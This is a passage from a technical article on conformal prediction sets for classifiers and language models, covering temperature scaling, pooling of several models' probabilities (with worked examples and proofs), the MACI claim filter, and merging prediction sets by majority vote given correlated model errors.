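The threshold drops by 0.20 and A's score by 0.35, and scaling expands the set from {A} to three options. The hard question's probabilities were already spread out, so flattening them further lowered those of its leading options less than it lowered A's. With a high coverage target, the threshold tends to come from such hard questions, while most new questions have one dominant answer.

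Dabah and Tirer support this explanation with a theorem about small changes to a list of probabilities. The theorem applies only when T exceeds a bound. They call a full analysis very challenging and leave the improvement in class coverage to future research. LAC avoids the growth because it compares single probabilities with the threshold, so long tails of improbable options don't add up in its scores.

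### Choosing the temperature for small sets

In *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried six calibration methods with a ResNet50 on CIFAR-100. All six reduced the calibration error and enlarged the APS sets. Temperature scaling cut the error from 8.8% to 3.6% and raised the average set size from 4.9 to 6.7 classes. Mixup, which trains the network on blended images, produced the lowest error, 3.0%, and the largest sets, averaging 12.5 classes. LAC sets showed no clear relation to calibration. If raising T enlarges APS sets, lowering it might shrink them, and Xi, Huang and colleagues tested this next.

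The researchers then chose T to make the sets small. Their method, ConfTS, minimises the average of

(q̂(T) − s_T(x, y))²

over labelled examples, where s_T(x, y) is the APS score of the true answer at temperature T. A perfect set would stop exactly at the true answer, so a threshold close to that answer's score leaves few unnecessary options. ConfTS computes q̂(T) on half of a separate tuning set and the squared difference on the other half, which keeps the examples for the final threshold out of the choice.

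On ImageNet at α = 0.1, ConfTS selected temperatures between 0.52 and 0.79 for six networks, all below 1, the value that leaves the probabilities unchanged. The APS sets shrank by 38% to 84%. For ResNet50, the average set size fell from 9.06 to 4.79 classes, with coverage still at 90%. At much lower temperatures, between 0.12 and 0.2, the computer rounded some small probabilities to zero, and the sets became large again, with coverage above the target.

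Dabah and Tirer varied T from 0.3 to 2 and found that lower temperatures gave smaller APS and RAPS sets but larger class gaps on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. Xi and colleagues acknowledge that ConfTS may not help coverage within groups. Someone who cares only about average set size may also do better with plain LAC. For DenseNet121 on ImageNet, ConfTS reduced the average APS set to 4.75 classes, while untuned LAC averaged 2.73 in Dabah and Tirer's experiment. The two papers used different data splits, but their untuned APS averages were close, at 9.3 and 9.6.

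Reducing the largest sets can matter more than reducing the average size. *Conformal Predictions for Human Action Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2025) looks for the temperature that shortens sets around the 90th to 97.5th percentiles of size, a choice that increased the average. A team whose reviewers can handle three candidates but not thirty might accept that increase.

*Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* (2025) appears to contradict the case for high confidence. Entropy measures how spread out a list of probabilities is, so confident predictions have low entropy. In an experiment that trained an extra module on the outputs of a CIFAR-100 classifier, the average set grew from 17.3 to 58.6 classes as entropy fell from 6.3 to 1.1. Training can change each question's probabilities separately and create new confident errors, whereas lowering the temperature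 makes existing errors more confident but leaves the ranking on each question intact. The paper's temperature experiments are hard to compare with others because the printed formula divides probabilities, rather than logits, by T.

Theory doesn't settle whether more confident predictions give larger or smaller sets. Xi and colleagues prove an upper bound on average APS set size that falls as the temperature T falls, while *Conformal Correction for Efficiency May be at Odds with Entropy* proves one that falls as entropy rises, provided entropy is already high. The two results are compatible because the actual size can rise or fall while staying below both bounds.

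Later image experiments suggest that the direction of the temperature change matters more than whether calibration improves. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), the fitted temperature sharpened the probabilities of a MobileNet and a DenseNet but softened those of a ResNet. For the ResNet, APS and RAPS sets grew, while LAC sets hardly changed. *LATA* (2026) varied the temperature T between 0.6 and 1.4 in medical models that process images and text. Higher temperatures enlarged APS and RAPS sets but barely changed LAC sets.

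### Language models

Some of the evidence on language models comes from classifiers built on top of them. Xi and colleagues added a trainable output layer to GPT-Neo-1.3B and used it to classify texts. On DBpedia, which has 14 categories, ConfTS reduced the average size of the APS sets from 3.17 to 2.18. On AG News, which has four, the average fell from 2.02 to 1.91. The pattern matches the image results, but these models didn't answer questions from a prompt.

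In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Mariya (2026) tested LAC with prompted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Jais-adapted-7B-chat, an Arabic-extended model. The test data were 2,816 English medical exam questions with four options each and 4,927 Arabic ones with four to six. Mariya used the probability that each model assigned to each option letter as its next token. Each of 100 random splits used a quarter of the questions to fit the temperature, a quarter to set the threshold and half to test. The values below are for a 90% target, before and after temperature scaling.

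| Model and questions | ECE | Average set size | One-answer sets | Sets with all options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 0.388 → 0.068 | 2.51 → 2.51 | 30.3% → 23.4% | 33.1% → 24.6% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 0.487 → 0.035 | 3.25 → 3.26 | 13.0% → 4.9% | 51.7% → 39.6% |
| Jais, English | 0.244 → 0.042 | 3.36 → 3.44 | 5.8% → 1.1% | 59.1% → 55.3% |
| Jais, Arabic | 0.308 → 0.042 | 3.63 → 3.68 | 1.9% → 0.2% | 58.9% → 66.6% |

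The expected calibration error (ECE) figures come from a separate set of 20 splits. Scaling removed 82% to 93% of the calibration error and left average set size almost unchanged. Coverage was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, coverage target and scaling.

In Qwen's English results, confident errors outnumbered the misses that a 90% target permits. Qwen gave its top answer a probability above 0.99 on 68.9% of the questions, but only 65.6% of those answers were right. The true answer therefore had a probability below 0.01 on almost 24% of all questions. Because the target permits only 10% misses, the raw cut-off had to be below 0.01. Even so, 30% of the sets held a single answer. Unlike the invented model, which split the remaining probability evenly, Qwen gave its lower options unequal probabilities, which still helped to separate plausible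 options from implausible ones.

Jais had a lower raw calibration error than Qwen but produced larger sets. On Arabic questions, its ECE after scaling was 0.042, and its sets contained 89% of the options on average. Randomly chosen sets would need to contain 90% of the options to reach 90% coverage. Jais was right on only 31% of the Arabic questions, and its confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On the 20% of questions with the widest gap between its top two options, its error rate was still 54%, compared with 69% overall. The same selection reduced Qwen's English error rate from 44% to 10%. Scaling calibrated Jais's probabilities mostly by pulling them towards its low average accuracy.

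Temperature scaling changed which questions received short sets. Qwen produced fewer one-answer sets after scaling, and the share of them that were right rose from 83.8% to 86.7% in English and from 70.8% to 78.1% in Arabic. A system that acts on one-answer sets would have acted less often and been wrong less often when it did, though still more than 10% of the time. Coverage also varied by subject. For scaled Qwen, it was 81% on English microbiology questions and 78% on Arabic surgery questions, where the samples were small.

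The study covers only two small models at reduced numerical precision. The English and Arabic exams differ in subject and difficulty, so Mariya doesn't attribute the differences in results to language. The study used only LAC, so it doesn't show whether recalibration enlarges APS sets on prompted questions as it does on images.

Stated probabilities, like those that Wang, Xie and colleagues collect, can behave quite differently from token probabilities. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) found a median stated confidence between 0.80 and 1.00 for every pairing of model and task. This median hardly changed with model size, so larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was higher and therefore closer to their stated confidence.

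The temperature that best corrected miscalibration also depended heavily on the task. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.97 on ARC, a set of science exam questions, and 8.94 on TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions. For Gemma3-4B, it was 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA.

A worse problem arises when higher stated confidence goes with lower accuracy. Mariya describes work by Abouzahir and colleagues that found this pattern when larger models reported their confidence on Arabic medical questions. A single temperature cannot correct this, because scaling does not distinguish the confident answers that are wrong from those that are right.

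These findings are about confidence rather than prediction sets, but the earlier examples suggest how the sets would behave. If a model states nearly the same high confidence on easy and hard questions, its sets can't be short for the easy ones and long for the hard ones. When many options tie at the same round number, a small change in α can also add them all at once. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, *Prune 'n Predict* (2025) mentions the alternative of asking the same question repeatedly and scoring the answers by their consistency. This takes more queries and still requires a model that tends to be less consistent when it is wrong.

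### When to recalibrate first

Recalibration is worth doing when people will use the probabilities directly. A company that acts whenever the chance of error is below 2% needs probabilities that match the model's accuracy, and so does a doctor who sees a percentage beside each option. Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures in such cases. One is fitted for calibration and produces the probabilities people see. The other is chosen for the desired balance of set size and class coverage and is used for APS or RAPS. Both are applied to the same network output, so the second temperature adds little computation.

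The calibrated temperature can also make sense for APS sets when even coverage across classes matters more than small sets, but the benefit is limited. In the six image experiments, scaling narrowed the APS class gap by 0.8 to 3.6 points, and on ImageNet it left gaps of about 14 points. Unlike separate thresholds for each class, a temperature doesn't guarantee coverage for any class. For an underconfident source, the fitted temperature is below 1, so calibrating it may also make the APS sets smaller.

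Any such temperature must still be chosen on different examples from those that set the threshold. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) chose the best of five temperatures on the calibration set itself, so its coverage of 89.7% was close to the 90% target but not guaranteed.

If LAC sets only need to be small, there is little reason to recalibrate, and the labelled examples are better used to set the threshold. With a 90% target and 200 examples all used for the threshold, the standard deviation of realised coverage is about 2.1 percentage points. Setting half of the examples aside to fit a temperature raises the standard deviation to 3.0 points.

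## Averaging several models' probabilities before setting the threshold

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, prove that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated models' probabilities is always miscalibrated, unless one model has all the weight. The conformal coverage guarantee still holds, but a badly chosen average can make the prediction sets larger.

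### Averaging calibrated forecasts

Suppose a computer draws two independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An event happens with probability 0.1 if both bits are 0, 0.5 if exactly one is 1, and 0.9 if both are 1. Two forecasters know these rules, but each sees only one of the bits. A forecaster who sees a 1 averages 0.5 and 0.9 to get 0.7, because the other bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A forecaster who sees a 0 averages 0.1 and 0.5 to get 0.3. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, because for each one, the event happens in 70% of the cases where they forecast 0.7 and 30% of the cases where they forecast 0.3.

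| Bits | Share of cases | Forecasts | Average | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two zeros | 25% | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| one of each | 50% | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| two ones | 25% | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When both forecasters say 0.7, each has allowed for the chance that the bit it hasn't seen is a zero. The two forecasts together show that neither bit is a zero, but their average still includes both allowances. The average is therefore underconfident. The event happens 90% of the time when the average is 0.7 and 10% of the time when it is 0.3.

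A short calculation shows that this happens with any two calibrated forecasts p₁ and p₂ that sometimes differ. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let q = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ be the pool, with positive weights that sum to one. Calibration of each source means that E[Y·p_i] = E[p_i²], where E stands for the average over all cases. Since

q² = w₁p₁² + w₂p₂² − w₁w₂(p₁ − p₂)²,

it follows that

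E[(Y − q)·q] = w₁w₂ · E[(p₁ − p₂)²].

If the pool were calibrated, the left side would be zero. The right side is positive unless the two forecasts always agree, so the pool is miscalibrated. Because the pool is right on average over all cases, a positive value means that the event tends to happen more often than q when q is high and less often when q is low. In the example, both sides equal 0.02.

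This error grows with the disagreement between the sources. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2026) proves a similar result for a broad family of scoring rules, which are formulas for grading forecasts against outcomes. Under every rule in the family, a pool of calibrated forecasts is underconfident by an amount that depends on how much the forecasts disagree.

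The same disagreement also makes the pool more accurate than its average member. The Brier score, one of the rules Krüger covers, is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. For this score,

pool's score = weighted average of the sources' scores − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the weighted average squared distance between the sources and the pool. Each forecaster in the example scores 0.21, the disagreement is 0.02, and the pool scores 0.19. Correcting the pool's underconfidence would reduce its score further, to 0.17. The formula compares the pool with the average source and not with the best one, so a pool that includes a poor model can still be worse than its best member.

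### Averaging overconfident forecasts

Suppose instead that both forecasters exaggerate, giving a probability of 0.9 after a one and 0.1 after a zero. Each is overconfident, since the event happens in only 70% of the cases where a forecaster gives 0.9. Their average is 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, which matches the true probability in every case. Averaging makes forecasts less extreme whenever the forecasters disagree, and here it exactly offsets the exaggeration.

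The offset is rarely exact. If each forecaster gave 0.99 after a one and 0.01 after a zero, their average after two ones would be 0.99, but the true probability is 0.9. If both saw the same bit and gave 0.9 after a one, they would always agree, and the average would be as overconfident as either forecaster. Averaging two language models that have learned the same misconception would similarly fail to reduce their overconfidence.

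Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, studied experts' forecasts of numerical quantities. He proved that linearly pooling well-calibrated experts' forecasts can only reduce calibration, and showed with examples and data that an equal-weight pool of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts themselves. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the pool grew to five or six experts and only modestly after that.

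Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, explain both effects with one theorem. For each case, they take the probability the forecast gave to values at or below the actual outcome. If the forecasts are calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083. If the forecasts are too narrow, too many outcomes land near the ends of the predicted range, and the variance is higher.

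The pool's number for a case is the weighted average of its members' numbers, so its variance cannot exceed the largest variance among the members. If the members are calibrated but differ, the pool's variance is below 1/12, so the pool is underconfident. Overconfident members have variances above 1/12, and pooling often brings the variance closer to 1/12. Gneiting and Ranjan suggest that this helps explain why linear pools work well in practice, where individual forecasts are often too narrow.

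### Correcting an underconfident pool

Ranjan and Gneiting proposed the beta-transformed linear pool to correct the error. It first computes the linear pool and then applies an increasing curve:

P(event) = B(w₁p₁ + … + w_Np_N; a, b).

Here B(·; a, b) is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with positive parameters a and b. With a = b = 1, the curve leaves the pooled probabilities unchanged. When a and b are equal and larger than 1, it moves probabilities away from 0.5. In the two-bit example, a = b = 5 turns 0.7 into 0.901 and 0.3 into 0.099, and leaves 0.5 unchanged. These values almost exactly match the true probabilities.

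An analyst estimates a, b and the weights together on labelled examples, by maximising the average log of the probability or density that the pool assigns to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Ranjan tested this in a simulation with three calibrated forecasters, fitting each pool on 500 cases and evaluating it on another 500. All three forecasters knew one shared variable, and each also knew one private variable. In the table, the spread is a typical standard deviation of the forecast, and a higher log score is better.

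| Forecast | Variance (0.083 is ideal) | Spread | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three individual forecasters | 0.081 to 0.086 | 1.73 to 1.79 | −2.022 to −1.992 |
| Linear pool | 0.066 | 1.94 | −1.922 |
| Beta-transformed pool | 0.084 | 1.57 | −1.886 |

The linear pool's forecasts were wider than those of any of the three forecasters, yet it had a better log score than all of them. The beta transformation removed the pool's underconfidence and improved its score again.

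The correction uses only the average, so it cannot recover information lost in averaging. For example, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 have the same average as two forecasts of 0.5, so the correction returns the same probability for both pairs, even if the event is more likely in one case than in the other.

The formula applies to yes-or-no events and to numerical quantities. For a question with ten unordered options, temperature scaling with T below 1 can adjust the pooled probabilities in a similar way. In the two-bit example, T = 0.39 also turns 0.7 into 0.9.

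### When one source nearly rules out the truth

The linear and logarithmic pools differ most when one model gives the true answer a probability close to zero. Suppose three equally weighted models answer a yes-or-no question whose true answer is yes, and two of them give yes a probability of 0.9.

| Third model's probability for yes | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
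| 0.000001 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Both versions of the third model strongly favour no, and a realistic amount of evidence could hardly justify the difference between 0.02 and one in a million. That difference barely changes the linear pool's result but reverses the logarithmic pool's. In a linear pool, a source with weight w cannot lower an option's probability below 1 − w times the average of the other sources. A logarithmic pool has no such limit, so one source can bring an option's probability to zero. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore restrict their version of the logarithmic pool to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

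These vetoes can make prediction sets useless. Suppose ten models each give the true answer a probability of zero on 2% of questions, with no two doing so on the same question. The logarithmic pool then gives the true answer zero on 20% of questions, so its LAC score on those questions is 1. At a 90% target and with a large calibration set, the threshold is then 1, and every set contains every option. This is a practical risk with models that state their probabilities as round numbers. A user can avoid it by raising any probability below a minimum, such as 0.001, to that minimum and rescaling the list before pooling, provided that the minimum is fixed before calibration.

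The logarithmic pool can be better when each source has good evidence against a different wrong answer. Suppose one model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49, and another gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The linear pool gives A a probability of 0.49, the same as each model does, while the logarithmic pool gives it 0.71. If the three answers were equally likely beforehand and the models' evidence is independent given the true answer, the correct probability is 0.92, so the logarithmic pool is closer but still too low.

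The choice also depends on how the user measures distance between probability lists. Krüger proves that, for every scoring rule in the family he studies, the linear pool has the smallest weighted average distance from its sources. The logarithmic score lies outside that family because its distance depends on the order in which the lists are compared. The logarithmic pool is closest to the sources in one order, and the linear pool is closest in the other. The pool that best represents a consensus in this sense may not give the smallest prediction sets.

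### Coverage, and the order of the candidates

The conformal guarantee holds for either pool, calibrated or not, as long as the models, prompts and weights stay fixed. The pool is then a fixed scoring function, so the rank argument applies as it does for one model. This approach needs only one threshold, unlike methods that calibrate the models separately and then combine the resulting prediction sets by vote.

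In the two-bit example, correcting the pool doesn't change the LAC sets. When the forecasters agree, the pool gives their favoured answer, yes or no, a probability of 0.7, and that answer is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, both answers get 0.5. With a 90% target and a large calibration set, the cut-off is a probability of 0.5, so the set contains one answer when the forecasters agree and both when they disagree. Coverage is 95% and the average set size is 1.5.

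The correction raises the favoured answer's probability from 0.7 to 0.9, but the cut-off is still 0.5 and every set stays the same because the correction is increasing and symmetric. If the correction is g, symmetry means that g(1 − p) = 1 − g(p), so the same increasing function applies to the probabilities of yes and of no. A beta transformation with unequal a and b lacks this symmetry and can reorder scores across questions.

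The miscalibrated pool also gives smaller sets than either calibrated forecaster. A single forecaster's favoured answer is right only 70% of the time, so a 90% coverage target requires including both answers in every set. Pooling helps here because it separates the questions on which the forecasters agree from those on which they disagree.

Pooling can also damage the order of the candidates. Suppose a good model answers ten-option questions. It gives its top answer 0.91 and each other option 0.01, and it is right 91% of the time. A second model gives 0.99 to an option it picks at random and splits the rest evenly. In an equal-weight pool, the two models' choices have these probabilities when they disagree, which happens on 90% of questions:

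| | Good model's choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Second model | 0.001 | 0.99 |
| Pool | 0.456 | 0.500 |

The pool ranks the random choice first, so the accuracy of the top answer falls from 91% to 10%. At a 90% target and with a large calibration set, the good model alone gives a one-answer set on every question. The pool gives two answers on nine questions out of ten, an average of 1.9 per question. Its coverage is still about 92%, because the threshold is loose enough to include the good model's choice.

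Raising the good model's weight to 0.6 restores the original order and the one-answer sets, as does calibrating the second model before pooling. A calibrated random guesser gives each option a probability of 0.1, and averaging the good model with these equal probabilities leaves the LAC sets unchanged. Pooling is therefore an exception to the advice that there is little reason to recalibrate for LAC. An overconfident model influences the pool's order more than its accuracy justifies, and recalibrating it works like reducing its weight.

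### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are the usual default. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) calls them the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts and cites a 1993 remark by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do at least as well as fancier methods. Equal weights also need no labelled data, so every labelled example can be used to set the threshold. They fail when one source is much worse than the others but at least as confident, as in the example with the random guesser.

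The conformal guarantee allows three kinds of weights.

- Weights that the user fixes in advance, such as equal weights.
- Weights that the user learns on labelled examples that play no part in setting the threshold.
- Weights that a fixed rule computes for each case from the question and the models' outputs.

With the third kind, each weight w_i becomes a function w_i(x) of the case, but the score is still one fixed function of the case and the candidate. The rule for setting the weights could favor chemistry models on chemistry questions, or models whose probabilities are less spread out. Krüger considers weights that depend on how much the forecasts disagree. The rule can be learned from separate examples, but it must not use the true answer of the case, and the user must not adjust it after looking at the calibration answers.

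Tuning the averaging weights on the calibration data breaks the coverage proof, as using that data to choose a prompt does. Swapping the new case with a calibration case can then change the weights and therefore every score, so the new case's score is no longer equally likely to have each rank.

The loss can be calculated exactly in a small example. Let there be nine calibration examples and a 90% target, so that the threshold is the largest of nine scores. Two sources give the true answers independent scores, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Either source alone gives 90% coverage on average. Now suppose the user tries the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and keeps whichever gives the lower threshold, hoping for smaller sets. Coverage equals the average of the smaller of the two thresholds. Each threshold is at or below t with probability t⁹, so

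coverage = ∫₀¹ (1 − t⁹)² dt = 1 − 2/10 + 1/19 ≈ 85.3%.

With five such sources to choose from, coverage is about 78%. The loss is smaller with more calibration examples. Choosing between two sources lowers coverage by about 1.7 percentage points with 99 examples and 0.5 points with 999. The loss is also smaller when the sources' scores are correlated, because their thresholds then differ less. A search over all possible weights has more ways to fit noise in the calibration sample than a choice between two settings, so its loss could exceed these figures.

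### How much one source can move the pool

An average also limits how much a change in one source can affect the answer. Suppose the weights stay fixed and source i's probability for any option changes by at most ε_i. The pooled probability of each option then changes by at most

E = w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_Nε_N.

Let the pool's top answer lead the runner-up by m. In the worst case, the top answer loses E and another option gains E, so the top answer still leads by at least m − 2E. It therefore stays on top whenever

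m > 2(w₁ε₁ + w₂ε₂ + … + w_Nε_N).

In the first section's example of two models that disagree, the equal-weight linear pool gives C 0.545 and A 0.411, a lead of 0.134. If an update changes one model's probabilities by at most 0.10 and leaves the other model alone, E is 0.05. The lead exceeds 2E, which is 0.10, so C stays on top. If the update can change that model's probabilities by up to 0.15, 2E is 0.15, which is more than the lead, and the result no longer guarantees that C stays on top.

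If the models have equal weights and the probabilities from one of the N models change by at most ε, the lead only needs to exceed 2ε/N. This bound can't be improved in general, because with two options, lowering one option's probability raises the other's by the same amount. It applies only to linear pools whose weights stay fixed when the probabilities change. In the earlier table, lowering one model's probability by less than 0.02 moved the logarithmic pool from 0.54 to 0.04.

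The same reasoning applies to LAC sets. If the user keeps the old threshold, a candidate can enter or leave the set only if its pooled probability is within E of the cut-off. The set can therefore change even when the top answer doesn't. If the cut-off in the example is 0.40, A is in the set at 0.411, but a fall of 0.02 in its pooled probability would remove it. A stable top answer may still be wrong, because the bound concerns only how the models' outputs change.

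### Better pooling and useful output

*Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces MACI, a method that pools language models to remove false claims from long answers. MACI takes an answer already split into short factual claims and keeps some of them, aiming for a chosen probability, such as 90%, that every claim it keeps is true. Coverage here is the share of answers in which no false claim remains. Retention is the average share of claims kept. Like set size elsewhere, it measures how useful the output is, and higher retention is better at equal coverage.

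In the main experiments, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3 each write a probability that a claim is true, and the method combines these probabilities in a linear pool. Noh and colleagues use separate labelled data to choose the weights for each group of questions, minimising the share of false claims that pass a cut-off while keeping a required share of the true ones.

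The filter then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies their pooled probabilities in that order. For claims with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, the running products are 0.99, 0.94, 0.85 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the filter keeps the first three claims. If the probabilities were exact and the claims independent, the product would be the probability that all the retained claims are true. Neither assumption is safe, so the method sets the threshold from labelled answers. For each answer, it finds the lowest threshold that leaves no false claim, then takes a high quantile of these thresholds within each group. A random step at the boundary sometimes keeps one more claim, so that the filter doesn't remove more than necessary.

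Noh and colleagues compared MACI with two earlier conformal filters on three datasets. The filter by Mohri and Hashimoto uses one threshold for all claims, and the one by Cherian and colleagues adapts the threshold to each answer. Each dataset had 2,000 answers, with 1,500 for fitting and calibration and 500 for testing. The results are averages over 30 repetitions with a 90% target. Each cell gives coverage followed by retention.

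| Dataset | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian and colleagues | MACI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA, medical answers | 90%, 2% | 90%, 31% | 90%, 50% |
| WikiBio, short biographies | 90%, 1% | 89%, 11% | 90%, 25% |
| ExpertQA, experts' questions | 91%, 13% | 85%, 17% | 90%, 15% |

On the first two datasets, MACI kept far more claims at nearly the same coverage. On ExpertQA, its advantage over the single-threshold filter was only 2 points, and the adaptive filter kept more claims but missed the coverage target. ExpertQA also has the most reliable labels, because human experts checked the claims. For the other two, GPT-3.5-Turbo used reference texts to label the claims in its own answers, so the measured coverage depends on the quality of those labels.

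The table doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, because MACI's filter also multiplies probabilities across claims, while the earlier filters depend on a single extreme claim. Noh and colleagues also ran MACI without the pool, using the same frequency-based scores as the earlier methods. The next table compares the results on MedLFQA at a 90% target, for answers with low, medium and high estimated risk of containing false claims. Each cell again gives coverage, then retention.

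| Risk of false claims | Cherian and colleagues | MACI without the pool | MACI with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 91%, 41% | 91%, 49% | 89%, 52% |
| Medium | 90%, 39% | 91%, 46% | 91%, 46% |
| High | 89%, 22% | 90%, 36% | 89%, 41% |

Most of the improvement over the adaptive filter came from the new filter. Replacing the frequency scores with the pooled probabilities added between 0 and 5 points of retention, and coverage was 1 or 2 points lower in the two groups that gained. The comparison changes both the kind of score and the number of models, so it gives little evidence of how much of the gain comes from averaging.

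A more direct comparison on MedLFQA tested one judging model, then an equal-weight average of several models, then an average with MACI's tuned weights. At each step, the probabilities' mean squared error fell, fewer false claims passed when the threshold let through the required share of true claims, and retention rose. The models often disagreed about which false claims were false, so their errors could partly cancel. Retention also rose as the pool grew from one model to three, although Noh and colleagues chose the best combination at each size.

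Their theory supports a link between accurate probabilities and retention, but only for a simpler filter that keeps each claim whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold τ. Let p* be the claim's exact probability of being true and p̂ the estimate. The two lead to different decisions only if p* lies within some distance ε of τ or if p̂ is wrong by more than ε. If the share of claims with p* within ε of τ is at most C·ε^β, where C and β are constants, then

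|retention with p̂ − retention with p*| ≤ E[(p̂ − p*)²] / ε² + C·ε^β.

The bound shrinks as the mean squared error falls. When the sources disagree, averaging their probabilities gives a lower mean squared error than the average of their individual errors. The bound doesn't cover MACI's running product or the change in the threshold when the probabilities change.

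## Merging prediction sets from separately calibrated models

Pooling requires each model's probabilities, but some organisations share only prediction sets, for example to protect private data. Suppose K suppliers each send one set per case, and each supplier's sets contain the true answer with probability at least 1 − α. A user can merge these sets without knowing how the suppliers built them, but the merged set may have lower coverage than the individual sets.

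### Union, intersection and majority vote

The union keeps every option that appears in at least one set. Its coverage is at least 1 − α because it contains every supplier's set, but it is often too large to be useful. The intersection keeps only the options that appear in all K sets, so it misses the true answer whenever any supplier's set does. The suppliers' miss rates add up to at most Kα, so the intersection's coverage is at least 1 − Kα. With α = 0.1, this lower bound is 70% for three sets and 0% for ten.

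The majority vote keeps an option if more than half of the sets contain it. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) show in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that if each set has coverage at least 1 − α, the majority vote has coverage at least 1 − 2α. This holds for any number of sets, even if the models' errors depend on one another in unknown ways. The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be large when its average is small.

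1. Let M be the share of the K sets that leave out the true answer. Each set leaves it out with probability at most α, so the average of M is at most α.
2. The majority vote misses the true answer only if M is at least 1/2.
3. Since M is never negative, its average is at least 1/2 times the probability that M is at least 1/2.
4. That probability is therefore at most 2α.

Step 1 doesn't need independence, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages whether or not the errors are related. With three sets, the majority vote misses only if M is at least 2/3, so by the same steps the miss rate is at most 0.1 / (2/3), or 15%. To guarantee 90% coverage after the vote, the user would need 93.3% coverage from each of the three suppliers. With two sets, the majority vote is the same as the intersection.

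The actual coverage depends on how the errors overlap. The table shows four possibilities for three suppliers that each miss exactly 10% of the time.

| Pattern of errors | Union | Majority vote | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never coincide | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Independent | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |
| All three always coincide | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Coincide in pairs | 100% | 85% | 85% |

If the errors are independent, exactly two sets miss with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 2.7%, and all three miss with probability 0.1%. In the last row, each of the three pairs of suppliers misses together on a different 5% of cases. Each supplier belongs to two pairs, so it misses on 10% of cases, but two of the three sets miss on 15% of cases.

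If three suppliers each miss 10% of the time, the vote's coverage is below a single supplier's 90% exactly when cases with two misses are more common than cases with one. A user with some labelled examples can count both.

The majority vote can also produce a set smaller or larger than all of the original sets. Merging {A}, {B} and {C} gives an empty set, while merging {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} gives {A, B, C}. Gasparin and Ramdas prove that the merged set is at most twice the average size of the original sets. They also note that it is empty with probability at most 2α, since an empty set never contains the true value.

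### How often models err together

Gasparin and Ramdas point out that prediction sets from separately built models all concern the same random target, so their errors are related even if the suppliers use independent data. For example, suppose that three models miss only on the hardest eighth of questions, where each misses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Each model's overall coverage is 90%, but at least two miss on 89.6% of the hard questions, so the majority-vote set contains the true answer only 88.8% of the time. Shared training data can increase the overlap, because models may learn the same errors from it.

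*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used published model answers to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

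Models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after adjusting for company and other shared features. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. The data are from 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover 2026 models. If agreement kept rising with accuracy, newer models would agree more often.

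The majority vote's coverage is determined by how often the models are wrong together, not by whether their wrong answers agree. If two of three one-answer sets are wrong, the vote excludes the correct answer even when they name different options. When they name the same option, the vote returns that wrong answer instead of an empty set, which hides the error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines joint error and agreement in one measure. Among pairs of sampled answers with at least one error, it counts the share in which both models give the same wrong answer.

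Models also err together far more often than they would if their errors were independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of roughly 12,000 in MMLU-Pro, that all 37 models answered incorrectly. Even if each model had been wrong on 80% of the questions, independent errors would have produced only about three such cases. Some of the 160 may have mistakes in the answer key, and the study counts wrong top answers, not prediction sets that omit the correct answer. Still, the result makes the 97.2% in the table optimistic for language models.

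### Weights, randomness and order

A user who trusts some suppliers more than others can give each set a weight w_k, with weights that sum to one, and keep an option if the sets containing it have a total weight above 1/2. If supplier k's actual miss rate is α_k, the coverage is at least

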